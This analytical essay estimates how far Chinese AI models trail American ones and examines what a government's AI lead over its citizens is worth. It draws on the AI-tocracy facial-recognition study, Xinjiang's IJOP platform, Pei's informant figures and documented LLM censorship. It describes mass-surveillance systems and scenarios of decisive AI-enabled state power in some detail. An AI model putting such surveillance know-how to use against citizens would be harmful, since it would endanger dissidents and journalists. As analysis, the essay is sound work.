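Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3 was level with the best American model at writing low-level code for AI chips. It was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and about five months behind on ECI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a model that was seven months old. As scaling01 points out, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, so it mostly measures everyday usefulness. Developers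 also watch that index closely and have good reason to train for it. None of these tests measures how well a model finds the organisers of a protest in police files, so a government interested in that would have to run its own test.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If a follower releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind on release, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release. The average lag is then five months, but measuring only on release days would give two.

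The scores are noisy as well. Epoch's average gap between open-weight and closed models is eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But its confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model of spring 2026, is 11 points wide, from 148 to 159. Some of this uncertainty presumably shifts all the models' scores together, so it has little effect on comparisons. Even so, a one-month difference between two estimates of the lead is probably too small to need an explanation.

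Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against drawing a single trend line. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from scale, then from step-by-step reasoning, and then from models that act as agents. At the start of each era a closed developer jumps ahead, and the others work out how it did so and close the gap. Open-weight models have matched the closed model that began each era in half the time it took in the era before. This catch-up time is in effect a forward-looking lag, calculated with hindsight.

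scaling01's forecast can also be partly checked already. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 by 4 November. That was seven months after Mythos Preview, which scaling01 rates almost equal to Fable 5, and sooner than any of scaling01's central estimates. But Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indices than on ECI, so the forecast may still turn out right by its own measure.

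### What shortens a lag

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this lets Chinese developers make larger and faster gains than they could alone. They also need fewer chips, because the American company whose model they distil produces the training data on its own computers. Once one Chinese developer has made these gains, others can distil its model instead of the American original.

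How much distillation helps is disputed. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied, according to Egypt Independent. In a statement translated by Georgetown University's CSET, China's commerce ministry called such charges baseless and cited how soon Chinese models follow American ones. That argument is weak, because successful distillation would also produce a short lag. Moonshot has a better defence in the timing. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so it can hardly have contributed to more than the last stages of training.

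On the Intelligence Index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, although they have fewer chips. Distillation would explain this, but scaling01 lists other possibilities. It may be easier to follow than to lead, because the leader has already shown which directions work and, as with the atomic bomb, that the thing can be done at all.

Published research and open weights help followers in the same way. Anyone, including the publisher's rivals, can take an open-weight model apart and build on it. The publisher benefits too. An interviewee named Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that open models let Chinese labs "enlist the global AI community" to improve and test their models.

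Researchers who change employers take know-how with them, including knowledge of failed experiments that nobody wrote up. The AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. The effect on the lag is unclear. American developers lose recruits, and their foreign rivals may keep them, but fewer people will later go home with experience from an American laboratory.

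### What lengthens a lag

Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American export controls have limited China's supply for years. Chinese companies got around the controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for such computing above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (陳, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. K4 may now not arrive until the middle of 2027, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same reporting.

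In the example above, a follower released a model every six months, and its lag averaged five months. If it released one only every 12 months, the average would rise to eight months, even if each model were still two months behind at release. A follower with fewer chips would probably also be further behind at each release.

The rule may have less effect than this suggests. Moonshot has rented more computing capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Other Chinese developers may depend less on foreign data centres. Graylin also told DW that earlier chip controls had made Chinese labs "more creative and efficient". Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

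American developers have also made distillation harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a much larger model, and one insider partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models because it was getting less out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If safeguards helped delay a flagship model, distillation must have been important to its developer. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* points out that the restrictions on distillation and chips have come at the same time. Each makes the other worse, because distillation let developers use fewer chips.

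Developers sometimes withhold their best models, which makes the true lag longer than the lag between public releases. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A withheld model adds to a government's lead only if the government also has access to it.

AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen lags much more. Staff from the non-profit evaluator METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its main measurement of the speedup is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but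 this drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, are slow to show that a leader has sped up. Suppose a leader is 7 months ahead and both sides have been improving at the same rate, and then only the leader doubles its rate. After a year, the backward-looking lag has grown only from 7 months to 9.5, but the follower would need 19 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. If the follower also doubles its rate when it reaches the level at which the leader did, the lag stays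 at 7 months throughout, even though the gap in capability doubles.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, and METR doesn't think faster growth in computing power explains the acceleration. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Better models would then speed up work on the next ones, and a leader could widen its lead.

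Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar model, in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

and draws a different conclusion. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The disagreement matters for how long leads last. If the models do most of the work, a follower can speed up in the same way once its own models are good enough. If experiments need ever more chips, a follower without them stays slow, and chip controls lengthen the lag by more than the delays at Moonshot suggest.

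### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). One measure of capability is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a person needs to do it. Between 2019 and 2024 this length doubled about every seven months for the best models, and scaling01 puts the current doubling time at about four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months.

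| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 2 | 4 |
| 14 months | 4 | 16 |

A seven-month lag can therefore mean a factor of two or of four, depending on the pace of progress. If the lag shrinks from seven months to 3.5 while progress doubles in speed, the factor stays the same. This is one reason not to read too much into the shrinking lags of the past two years.

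A factor of four means that the leader's model can finish an eight-hour task when the follower's can manage only a two-hour one. How much this helps a government depends on the task. Searching a million messages for mentions of a demonstration is a million short tasks, which an older or weaker model may do just as well and for much less money. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while a closed American model, five months older and of similar ability, cost $12.50 on the same tasks. CNAS says that China's security apparatus has already adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for mass surveillance. The lead should matter more for long tasks with many steps, such as breaking into an opposition party's network unaided, and AISI also found a larger gap on such tasks.

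### The time it takes to build something

Suppose a government's AI model is seven months ahead of others' and its adoption time, from getting a model to having a working system, is 24 months. Others will have an equally good model 17 months before the government's system works.

The government can avoid this if it designs the system so that the model can be replaced. The system then starts up in month 24 with the newest model available, and is still seven months ahead if the lag hasn't changed. Replacing a general model is often much easier than rebuilding the system around it, although someone has to check that the new model doesn't make different mistakes. The government also needs a supplier that will keep providing newer models.

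Rival states also take time to adopt AI. One that gets an equal model in month 7 and immediately starts on a similar system will finish it in month 31, seven months after the leader. One that waits until month 24 to see whether the leader's system works will finish in month 48. Slow adoption therefore wastes a lead in models, but it can produce a lead in working systems, which may last longer.

The opposition has less to build than the government. A newspaper that wants to search leaked documents, or a party that wants to translate its leaflets, can start using a model within weeks. In the example, the opposition could benefit from an equally capable model for months before the government's system opened. But once finished, that system could use the government's data, and its benefit to the government might outweigh the opposition's head start quite quickly.

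Countries that lead in making models don't necessarily lead in using them. According to the AI Index, the United States had the best models but ranked 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28%, against 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Neither country is a leading developer. Public use is only a rough guide to what ministries can do with AI, but it suggests that a country can make up for not inventing good models by buying them and putting them to use.

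### Would such a lead be decisive?

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. The series argues that if AI improves itself very rapidly, a lead of even a few months could be decisive, perhaps before anyone has deployed the new systems widely.

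The recent estimates in the table are all well under a year. As in Bostrom's example, the value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is somewhat more than ten times the normal speed. At ten times, a seven-month lead is worth about six years of ordinary progress, a serious advantage but much smaller than the coalition's over Iraq. For the same lead to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast as normal. METR's doubling is far below this, and it concerns AI models rather than weapons, which also need factories and tests. If acceleration compounds as Cotra fears, though, today's speed is a poor guide to next year's.

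The time adoption takes is also a weaker objection to some parts of the argument than to others. Hacking with an AI model doesn't require a factory or a trained police force. One of Aschenbrenner's examples is hacking that shuts down an enemy's military, and the same ability would let a ruler get into the phones of judges and journalists within days. But his picture of control at home requires millions of robotic police officers who obey a single leader, and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. According to the AI Index, robots that succeed at 89% of manipulation tasks in simulation manage only 12% of real household tasks. Even with a perfect model, a government would need years to build a robot police force, and other countries' models would improve in the meantime.

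Aschenbrenner thought the American lead might not last. He warned that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the models themselves, unless American companies greatly improved their security. He also expected electricity and construction to limit the largest projects more than chips would, and China is good at both. The trouble at Moonshot suggests that chips are still the tighter limit in 2026.

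A government with the best closed models has no lead in models over those of its own citizens who can buy the same ones. By Raschka's measure, it leads citizens who can only run open-weight models by about three months.

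## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese localities

Chinese police who bought facial recognition in the 2010s had a lead over the public that open-weight models could not have closed, because citizens lacked the cameras and identity photographs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the main statistical test of whether such a lead reduces unrest. It found that local police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. The companies that win the contracts also go on to write more software for both government and commercial customers, so repression may help a country build its AI industry.

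### How the study counts unrest and police AI

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It draws on more than 100 news sources for China, and Beraja and colleagues found 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They define unrest broadly, and only about a quarter of the events are protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. About 30% are demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and the rest are threats, such as a threat to start a boycott. Each event belongs to one of 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, which average about four million people each.

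The purchases come from a finance ministry database of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Beraja and colleagues count a contract as police facial recognition if the seller is one of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI and the buyer is a police department, a border or national security unit, or an office for domestic security or "smart city" management. Contracts for national surveillance programmes such as Skynet also count. This leaves 28,023 contracts. In one of them, from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

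This is a sensible way to sort three million contracts, but it will produce some errors. Some sellers, such as Hikvision, mainly make hardware, and a smart-city office may want its system for traffic. A contract also shows only that the police bought something, and they may hardly have used it.

### From unrest to purchases

The study first tests whether unrest leads to purchases. It compares each prefecture with itself at other times, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rise by 0.20 standard deviations. That means about 18 extra events in a quarter lead to roughly 0.7 of an extra contract, where the average is 1.7. (The conversion is rough. The averages in the paper's summary table imply almost 20,000 events, about twice the number in its text.)

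Purchases rise mostly in the quarter after the unrest, but they also rise slightly before it. The 2021 draft of *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, had instead reported no trend before the unrest.

Unrest and purchases might still have a common cause. A property crash, for example, could bring homeowners onto the streets and also make the city government nervous enough to buy cameras before anyone protests. To address this, Beraja and colleagues use the weather. Police budgets don't affect the weather, so if purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest probably caused them. A storm can keep protesters at home, slow down the police or create new grievances, and nobody knows in advance which effect will dominate in a given place. Beraja and colleagues therefore combined 18 weather measurements with one another and with whether unrest occurred elsewhere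 in China that day, then used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the most important was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rises from 0.20 to about 0.38. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because 0.38 comes from a single random split of the data, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24.

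The method also relies less on weather than it seems to. According to a footnote, weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest, so the prediction also needs information about unrest elsewhere. But unrest in many cities on the same day may follow a national scandal, and the cities where people care most about the scandal may also be those where the police are most worried. This would bring back some of the common causes that using weather was supposed to remove.

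### From purchases to less unrest

It is harder to show that the purchases work. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of cities could make it look as if facial recognition causes protest. As MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* notes, the authors accept that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest. Instead they test whether a prefecture that already has more police AI reacts less when conditions favour unrest. Leaving out the adjustments for each prefecture, each quarter and local GDP, their main estimate is

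unrest = 0.92W − 0.008A − 0.23(W × A)

W measures how favourable conditions are to unrest, as predicted from the weather and events elsewhere. A is the number of police facial-recognition contracts the prefecture had accumulated by the previous quarter. W, A and unrest are all measured in standard deviations from their averages. When conditions become one standard deviation more favourable, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI (A = 0), but by only 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI.

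Cameras seem to make the AI more effective. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cuts the reaction by more than half. Cameras alone have no such effect, presumably because the police still need to work out who is in the pictures.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about a half. The overall reduction in unrest is much smaller than a quarter. In the formula, extra AI reduces unrest when conditions favour unrest and increases it when they don't, though the increase is not statistically significant. Averaged over all conditions, one standard deviation more AI reduces unrest by 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events every three months, which is 6% of the average. This reduction is no longer distinguishable from zero after controlling for population.

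The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition limits unrest during a bad quarter than that it reduces a city's unrest in general. A ruler might be quite satisfied with this, since large outbreaks are more dangerous than small ones.

### Could something else explain it?

Prefectures did not buy facial recognition at random, so those that bought more may differ in other ways, such as having better-run governments. Beraja and colleagues check this by looking at AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought from the same firms. That AI reduces the reaction to favourable conditions by 0.04, which is not statistically significant, compared with 0.23 for police AI. But the difference between the two figures is only about one and a half times its margin of error (if the two estimates are independent), so the check is weaker than it looks. Past unrest and local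 politicians' chances of promotion don't explain the result.

Increased police hiring is unlikely to explain the result, because police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and controlling for past hiring hardly changes the estimate. These checks cover only the police, but Chinese cities also employ large numbers of grid workers, who each keep watch over a small neighbourhood. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that began tracking these workers digitally, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). A city that buys facial recognition may well buy the tracking system too, and the AI-tocracy study does not separate the two. Guo (2024) found in *Under Watchful Eyes* that more human agents made complaints less likely to escalate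 into unrest, but more cameras did not.

The most serious doubt about the AI-tocracy study concerns its use of news reports to measure protest. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022) compared sources on more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities. Social media captured 115 times as many protests as English-language international news and 74 times as many as domestic news. Zhang and Pan used social media to identify more than 100,000 collective action events in China between 2010 and 2017, whereas the AI-tocracy study includes at most a few thousand protests.

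Missing most protests matters mainly if the news misses a larger share in some places than in others. A city that buys facial recognition might also get better at keeping protests out of the news. If it hid a quarter of them, the data would look the same as if those protests had never happened. The effect of censorship on protest counts can be large. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, recorded 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes much of the fall to heavier censorship.

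Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that their own counts are very similar to Radio Free Asia's. They also find similar results for protests, demands and threats separately, although censors probably treat these differently. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, but all three counts could still fall if local officials learned to keep reporters away.

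A newer paper for an August 2026 conference, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, avoids some of the problem by using far more protests. It combines data on 136,330 protests with cameras detected by image recognition in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, while cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. This agrees well with the AI-tocracy study, which measured both protests and cameras differently. The result is still a correlation between police purchases and the number of protests.

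The same study tests whether cameras simply move protests elsewhere. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved to spots 200 to 400 metres from the cameras. Such short moves can't explain the AI-tocracy result, because the protests would still be in the same prefecture. People might also switch to other kinds of opposition. They don't seem to turn to public threats or demands, since facial recognition reduces those too, but the data would not include factory slowdowns or anonymous online complaints.

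Protest in China has also kept rising. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that such figures make the evidence for digital control ambiguous. They point out that the 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite surveillance, and suggest that being watched may erode the trust that keeps people from protesting. But a rising total is compatible with an effect of the size that Beraja and colleagues found, because there might have been even more protests without facial recognition, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge. The AI-tocracy study also explicitly does not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

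Beraja and colleagues have published their data, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The conference paper is the closest thing to one.

### How police contracts feed the AI industry

The second half of the study is about the companies that supply the technology. A police force that orders facial recognition pays the supplier, and may also let it train its software on government video and photographs. The supplier can then use what it has learned in other products, such as a system that recognises customers in shops. Beraja and colleagues therefore look at firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, and compare how much new software these firms registered before and after the contract.

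Two years after such a contract, a firm had produced about 11 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments, and the rest had no clear customer. Firms that won contracts had not been growing faster beforehand.

Any government contract might help a firm, so the authors also compare police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places.

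| Comparison | Extra products after two years | For governments | For commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police contract against no contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Police contract against another government contract | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| The same, after controlling for firm size and contract value | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

None of the figures in the last row is statistically significant, although the total stays at about four and becomes significant when predicted unrest replaces actual unrest. The paper argues that controlling for contract value removes part of the real effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the size of police contracts and that any equally large order might have the same effect.

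Police contracts helped the industry's commercial software about as much where there was little unrest as where there was more. The study found no sign that police contracts held back other facial-recognition firms, but it could not test whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

A count of software products is a poor measure of their quality. The paper describes most of them as small inventions, though its results hold when only new products and major upgrades are counted. Exports are better evidence of quality. Firms with police contracts were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, from a very low base. Chinese firms also held the top four places in an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy.

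The two halves of the study describe a loop in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts lead to more software, and AI helps to contain the next unrest. The loop looks weak for a single outbreak. The 18 extra events lead to about 0.7 of a police contract, but only about one police contract in 20 is a supplier's first, and the study measures the effect on software only for first contracts. If the extra contracts follow the same pattern, the outbreak produces about a third of one software product over two years. Later contracts probably add something, and the total across China could be large because the police buy so much, though most of that buying doesn't depend on any particular protest.

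The last part of the loop is also untested. Beraja and colleagues show that protest rises less under favourable conditions in prefectures with more police AI, but they don't compare newer and older software. All the prefectures could buy from the same Chinese firms, so they differed in how much AI they had adopted. The study therefore doesn't show whether Chinese police would have done worse with software a year or two behind the best in the world.

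### Would language models have the same effect?

The contracts in the study end in 2019, before police could buy anything like today's language models. Facial recognition helps police identify someone who has already appeared on camera. A language model could read complaints, chat messages and case files, and pick out a likely organiser before anyone has gathered. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that newer AI is making Chinese state control a "precision instrument". AsiaNews (2026) describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy for a system that would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports to spot "potential mass incidents" as they begin. But a patent doesn't show that the system works, and finding intentions in text is harder than matching a face to a photograph, because people can change what they write.

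The loop between police demand and innovation is probably weaker for language models than for facial recognition. Police had the millions of labelled faces that makers of facial recognition badly needed. Language models learn mostly from public text and code, and their developers are short of chips, which a police department can't supply. A large police order would still bring in money, but developers of general models can also sell to hundreds of millions of ordinary users, and those sales don't depend on repression.

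## How many people Chinese surveillance needs

In one week of June 2017, a police computer system in China's north-western region of Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. By the end of the week officials had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for political camps, and had put another 706 in criminal detention. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is the best-documented case of a government using computers to choose whom to detain. It also needed a great many officials to check the flagged names by hand.

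### The Xinjiang platform

Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that police and other officials used. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it, and published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could study the app's forms and instructions but not the central system.

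The platform tied its data to each person's national identity number. Some of the data came from machines, including street cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, devices that log nearby phones, and petrol stations where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. Officials collected the rest by asking people about their height, blood type, religion, bank accounts and relatives abroad.

The platform could flag people for using more electricity than usual, staying abroad "too long", leaving their home district without permission or being related to someone with a new phone number. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and treated avoiding the neighbours or seldom using the front door as suspicious. Little of this required AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered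 to somebody else.

Each flag became a task for an officer. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the app showed an officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer had to find out why and choose a reason from a menu, which included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further and reported back. For other tasks, officers questioned relatives or searched a phone.

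The figures for June 2017 come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), one of several leaked bulletins from the office that ran the crackdown. The bulletin covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang.

| What happened to the people flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
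| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Many of the checks ran into problems because people had moved away, phones weren't registered under real names, or identity papers belonged to the dead. Students and public officials were also awkward to deal with. The command responded with more labour, telling police, village organisations, visiting work teams and groups of ten households to go into homes and ask questions.

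Some clues in other bulletins were crude. Bulletin No. 9 (2017) lists 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times in under two years. Bulletin No. 2 (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and then applied for Chinese visas.

If two officials spend half a day on each of the 24,412 names, the work takes 24,412 person-days, or a full seven-day week for about 3,500 people. Xinjiang had enough staff for this. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 people from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly and report on them. That is about one for every 65 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Staffing all of China at that rate would take more than 21 million people. Even in Xinjiang the work was exhausting, and one official wrote that colleagues'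 eyes were "so tired and reddened".

It is hard to know how many of these people the authorities would have detained without the platform. If every week had been like that one in June, southern Xinjiang would have sent about 800,000 people to camps in a year, close to the estimates of up to a million held across the region. But the week may not have been typical, and village officials could have listed the devout and those with relatives abroad without any software.

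The platform also did things that would have been very hard to do by hand. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from detention, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should keep away from public places. The app also recorded where officials were when they filed their reports and scored their performance, which let party leaders supervise the people they depended on. According to ASPI, the police had orders to follow the platform's instructions without question, even though early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk.

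### Pei's case for informants and party organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China as a whole depends more on labour and organisation than on technology. His evidence comes mainly from yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements and sometimes give details about policing.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that 0.7% to 1.1% of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as the most ordinary kind of informant, mostly without pay. This excludes spies whom the police recruit directly. The Communist Party can find so many informants because it has branches in villages, factories and universities, and influence over people's careers. Party committees for political and legal affairs, which exist at every level of government, coordinate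 the work. Pei thinks a foreign government could buy China's cameras but would struggle to copy this organisation.

Most of what informants report is fairly mundane. In Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei says that only about 3% of it concerns "enemies" such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest tells the government what is going on in society. One police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of the police's own spies infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. About 40% watch places such as libraries and railway stations, and the other half pass on what they hear.

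China has few secret police. Pei estimates that the main domestic service has 60,000 to 100,000 officers, who leave routine surveillance to ordinary police stations. The unit in an average city gathers only several hundred useful pieces of intelligence a year, but some of these are valuable. In 2008, informants in Miyi county, in Sichuan, warned the police that schoolteachers were trying to organise a strike online. A few well-placed informants were enough for this kind of preventive repression, which AI is supposed to make easier.

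Pei estimates that the two main watchlists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, under 1% of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five to a single target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would require 37 to 64 million people, so they can only do it for a small minority. Pei thinks the system could break down if an economic slump drove another 1% of the population into protest.

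He is also sceptical about the devices themselves, because cameras need constant cleaning, a mask or hat makes a face hard to recognise, and a phone wrapped in aluminium foil can't be tracked. But ASPI reports that after the November 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns, police found and visited protesters at home who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers during the protests. Evading every device for a whole evening seems to be much harder than evading one.

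The 2022 protests also support Pei's claim that the system monitors known threats but cannot predict new ones. He was replying to Xiao (2019), who wrote in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that officials could use big data to anticipate protests and act first. The protests surprised Beijing, and Pei says officials in Shanghai lost valuable time waiting for instructions because it was a Saturday. The technology helped the police find protesters afterwards, but it had not deterred them from protesting.

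The disagreement is partly about sources. Yearbooks record what officials and informants did, so they make labour look important. Most accounts of high-tech surveillance rely on procurement records, which list equipment. Pei acknowledges that researchers know very little about how the technical systems work or how the police combine them with human work, so he may underrate the technology. The AI-tocracy study found that facial recognition limited unrest when conditions made it more likely.

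### Comparison with the Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in its last years, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. East Germany had 16.4 million people at the time.

| | East Germany, 1988–89 | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police | 91,015 | 60,000–100,000 |
| People per secret police officer | About 180 | 14,000–23,000 |
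| Informants | 189,000 | 9.8–15.4 million |
| People per informant | About 87 | 91–143 |

Relative to population, China has about a hundredth as many secret police as East Germany had, but almost as many informants. The police comparison overstates the difference, because the Stasi's staff also spied abroad and guarded buildings, while the Chinese figure leaves out the Ministry of State Security and the two million uniformed police who do much of the daily surveillance. Most Chinese informants also seem to have a looser role than the Stasi's, who worked in secret under aliases.

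China seems to have managed with a small secret police from the start by giving the work to ordinary police and party members. Pei's figures suggest that better technology is not the reason it needs so few. In the early 1950s, China had about 40,000 political police for nearly 600 million people, or one for every 15,000, which is within today's range. In 1993, long before facial recognition, the secret police in the city of Puyang made up only 2.4% of the local force.

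The East German case is also evidence against the idea that informants keep a regime in power. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that about 620,000 people informed for the Stasi at some point. Yet in December 1989 citizens began to occupy its offices, and in January they stormed its Berlin headquarters. The Stasi could hardly have recruited many more people. It had plenty of information about discontent by then, but its leaders could no longer rely on Soviet troops and were unwilling to shoot such large crowds.

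### Which uses of language models are documented

Language models can read, so they might take over some of the work that informants and clerks do now. The evidence that they already do so is strongest for censorship. ASPI concludes from company documents and a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025 that AI now does much of the censoring of the Chinese internet. Software scans posts, deletes clearly banned content within seconds and passes doubtful cases to people. Baidu's moderation service, for example, uses the company's Ernie language models in this way.

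Companies keep hiring reviewers because the software misses satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Junior reviewers most commonly earn 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840. Engineers use the mistakes that reviewers report to improve the software, so the job may gradually disappear.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset from one such system, with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that instruct a language model to sort them into 38 categories and rank how sensitive they are. The system's main purpose seems to be monitoring public opinion, an industry that employs tens of thousands of people. The exact origin of the data is unknown.

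The best evidence on policing comes from a user who asked ChatGPT to edit work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links this person to Chinese law enforcement. The reports described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. They also mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and the use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. OpenAI found posts and fake accounts online that matched some of the operations, such as a false obituary for a living dissident. OpenAI could not check the reports' claims about the models this way.

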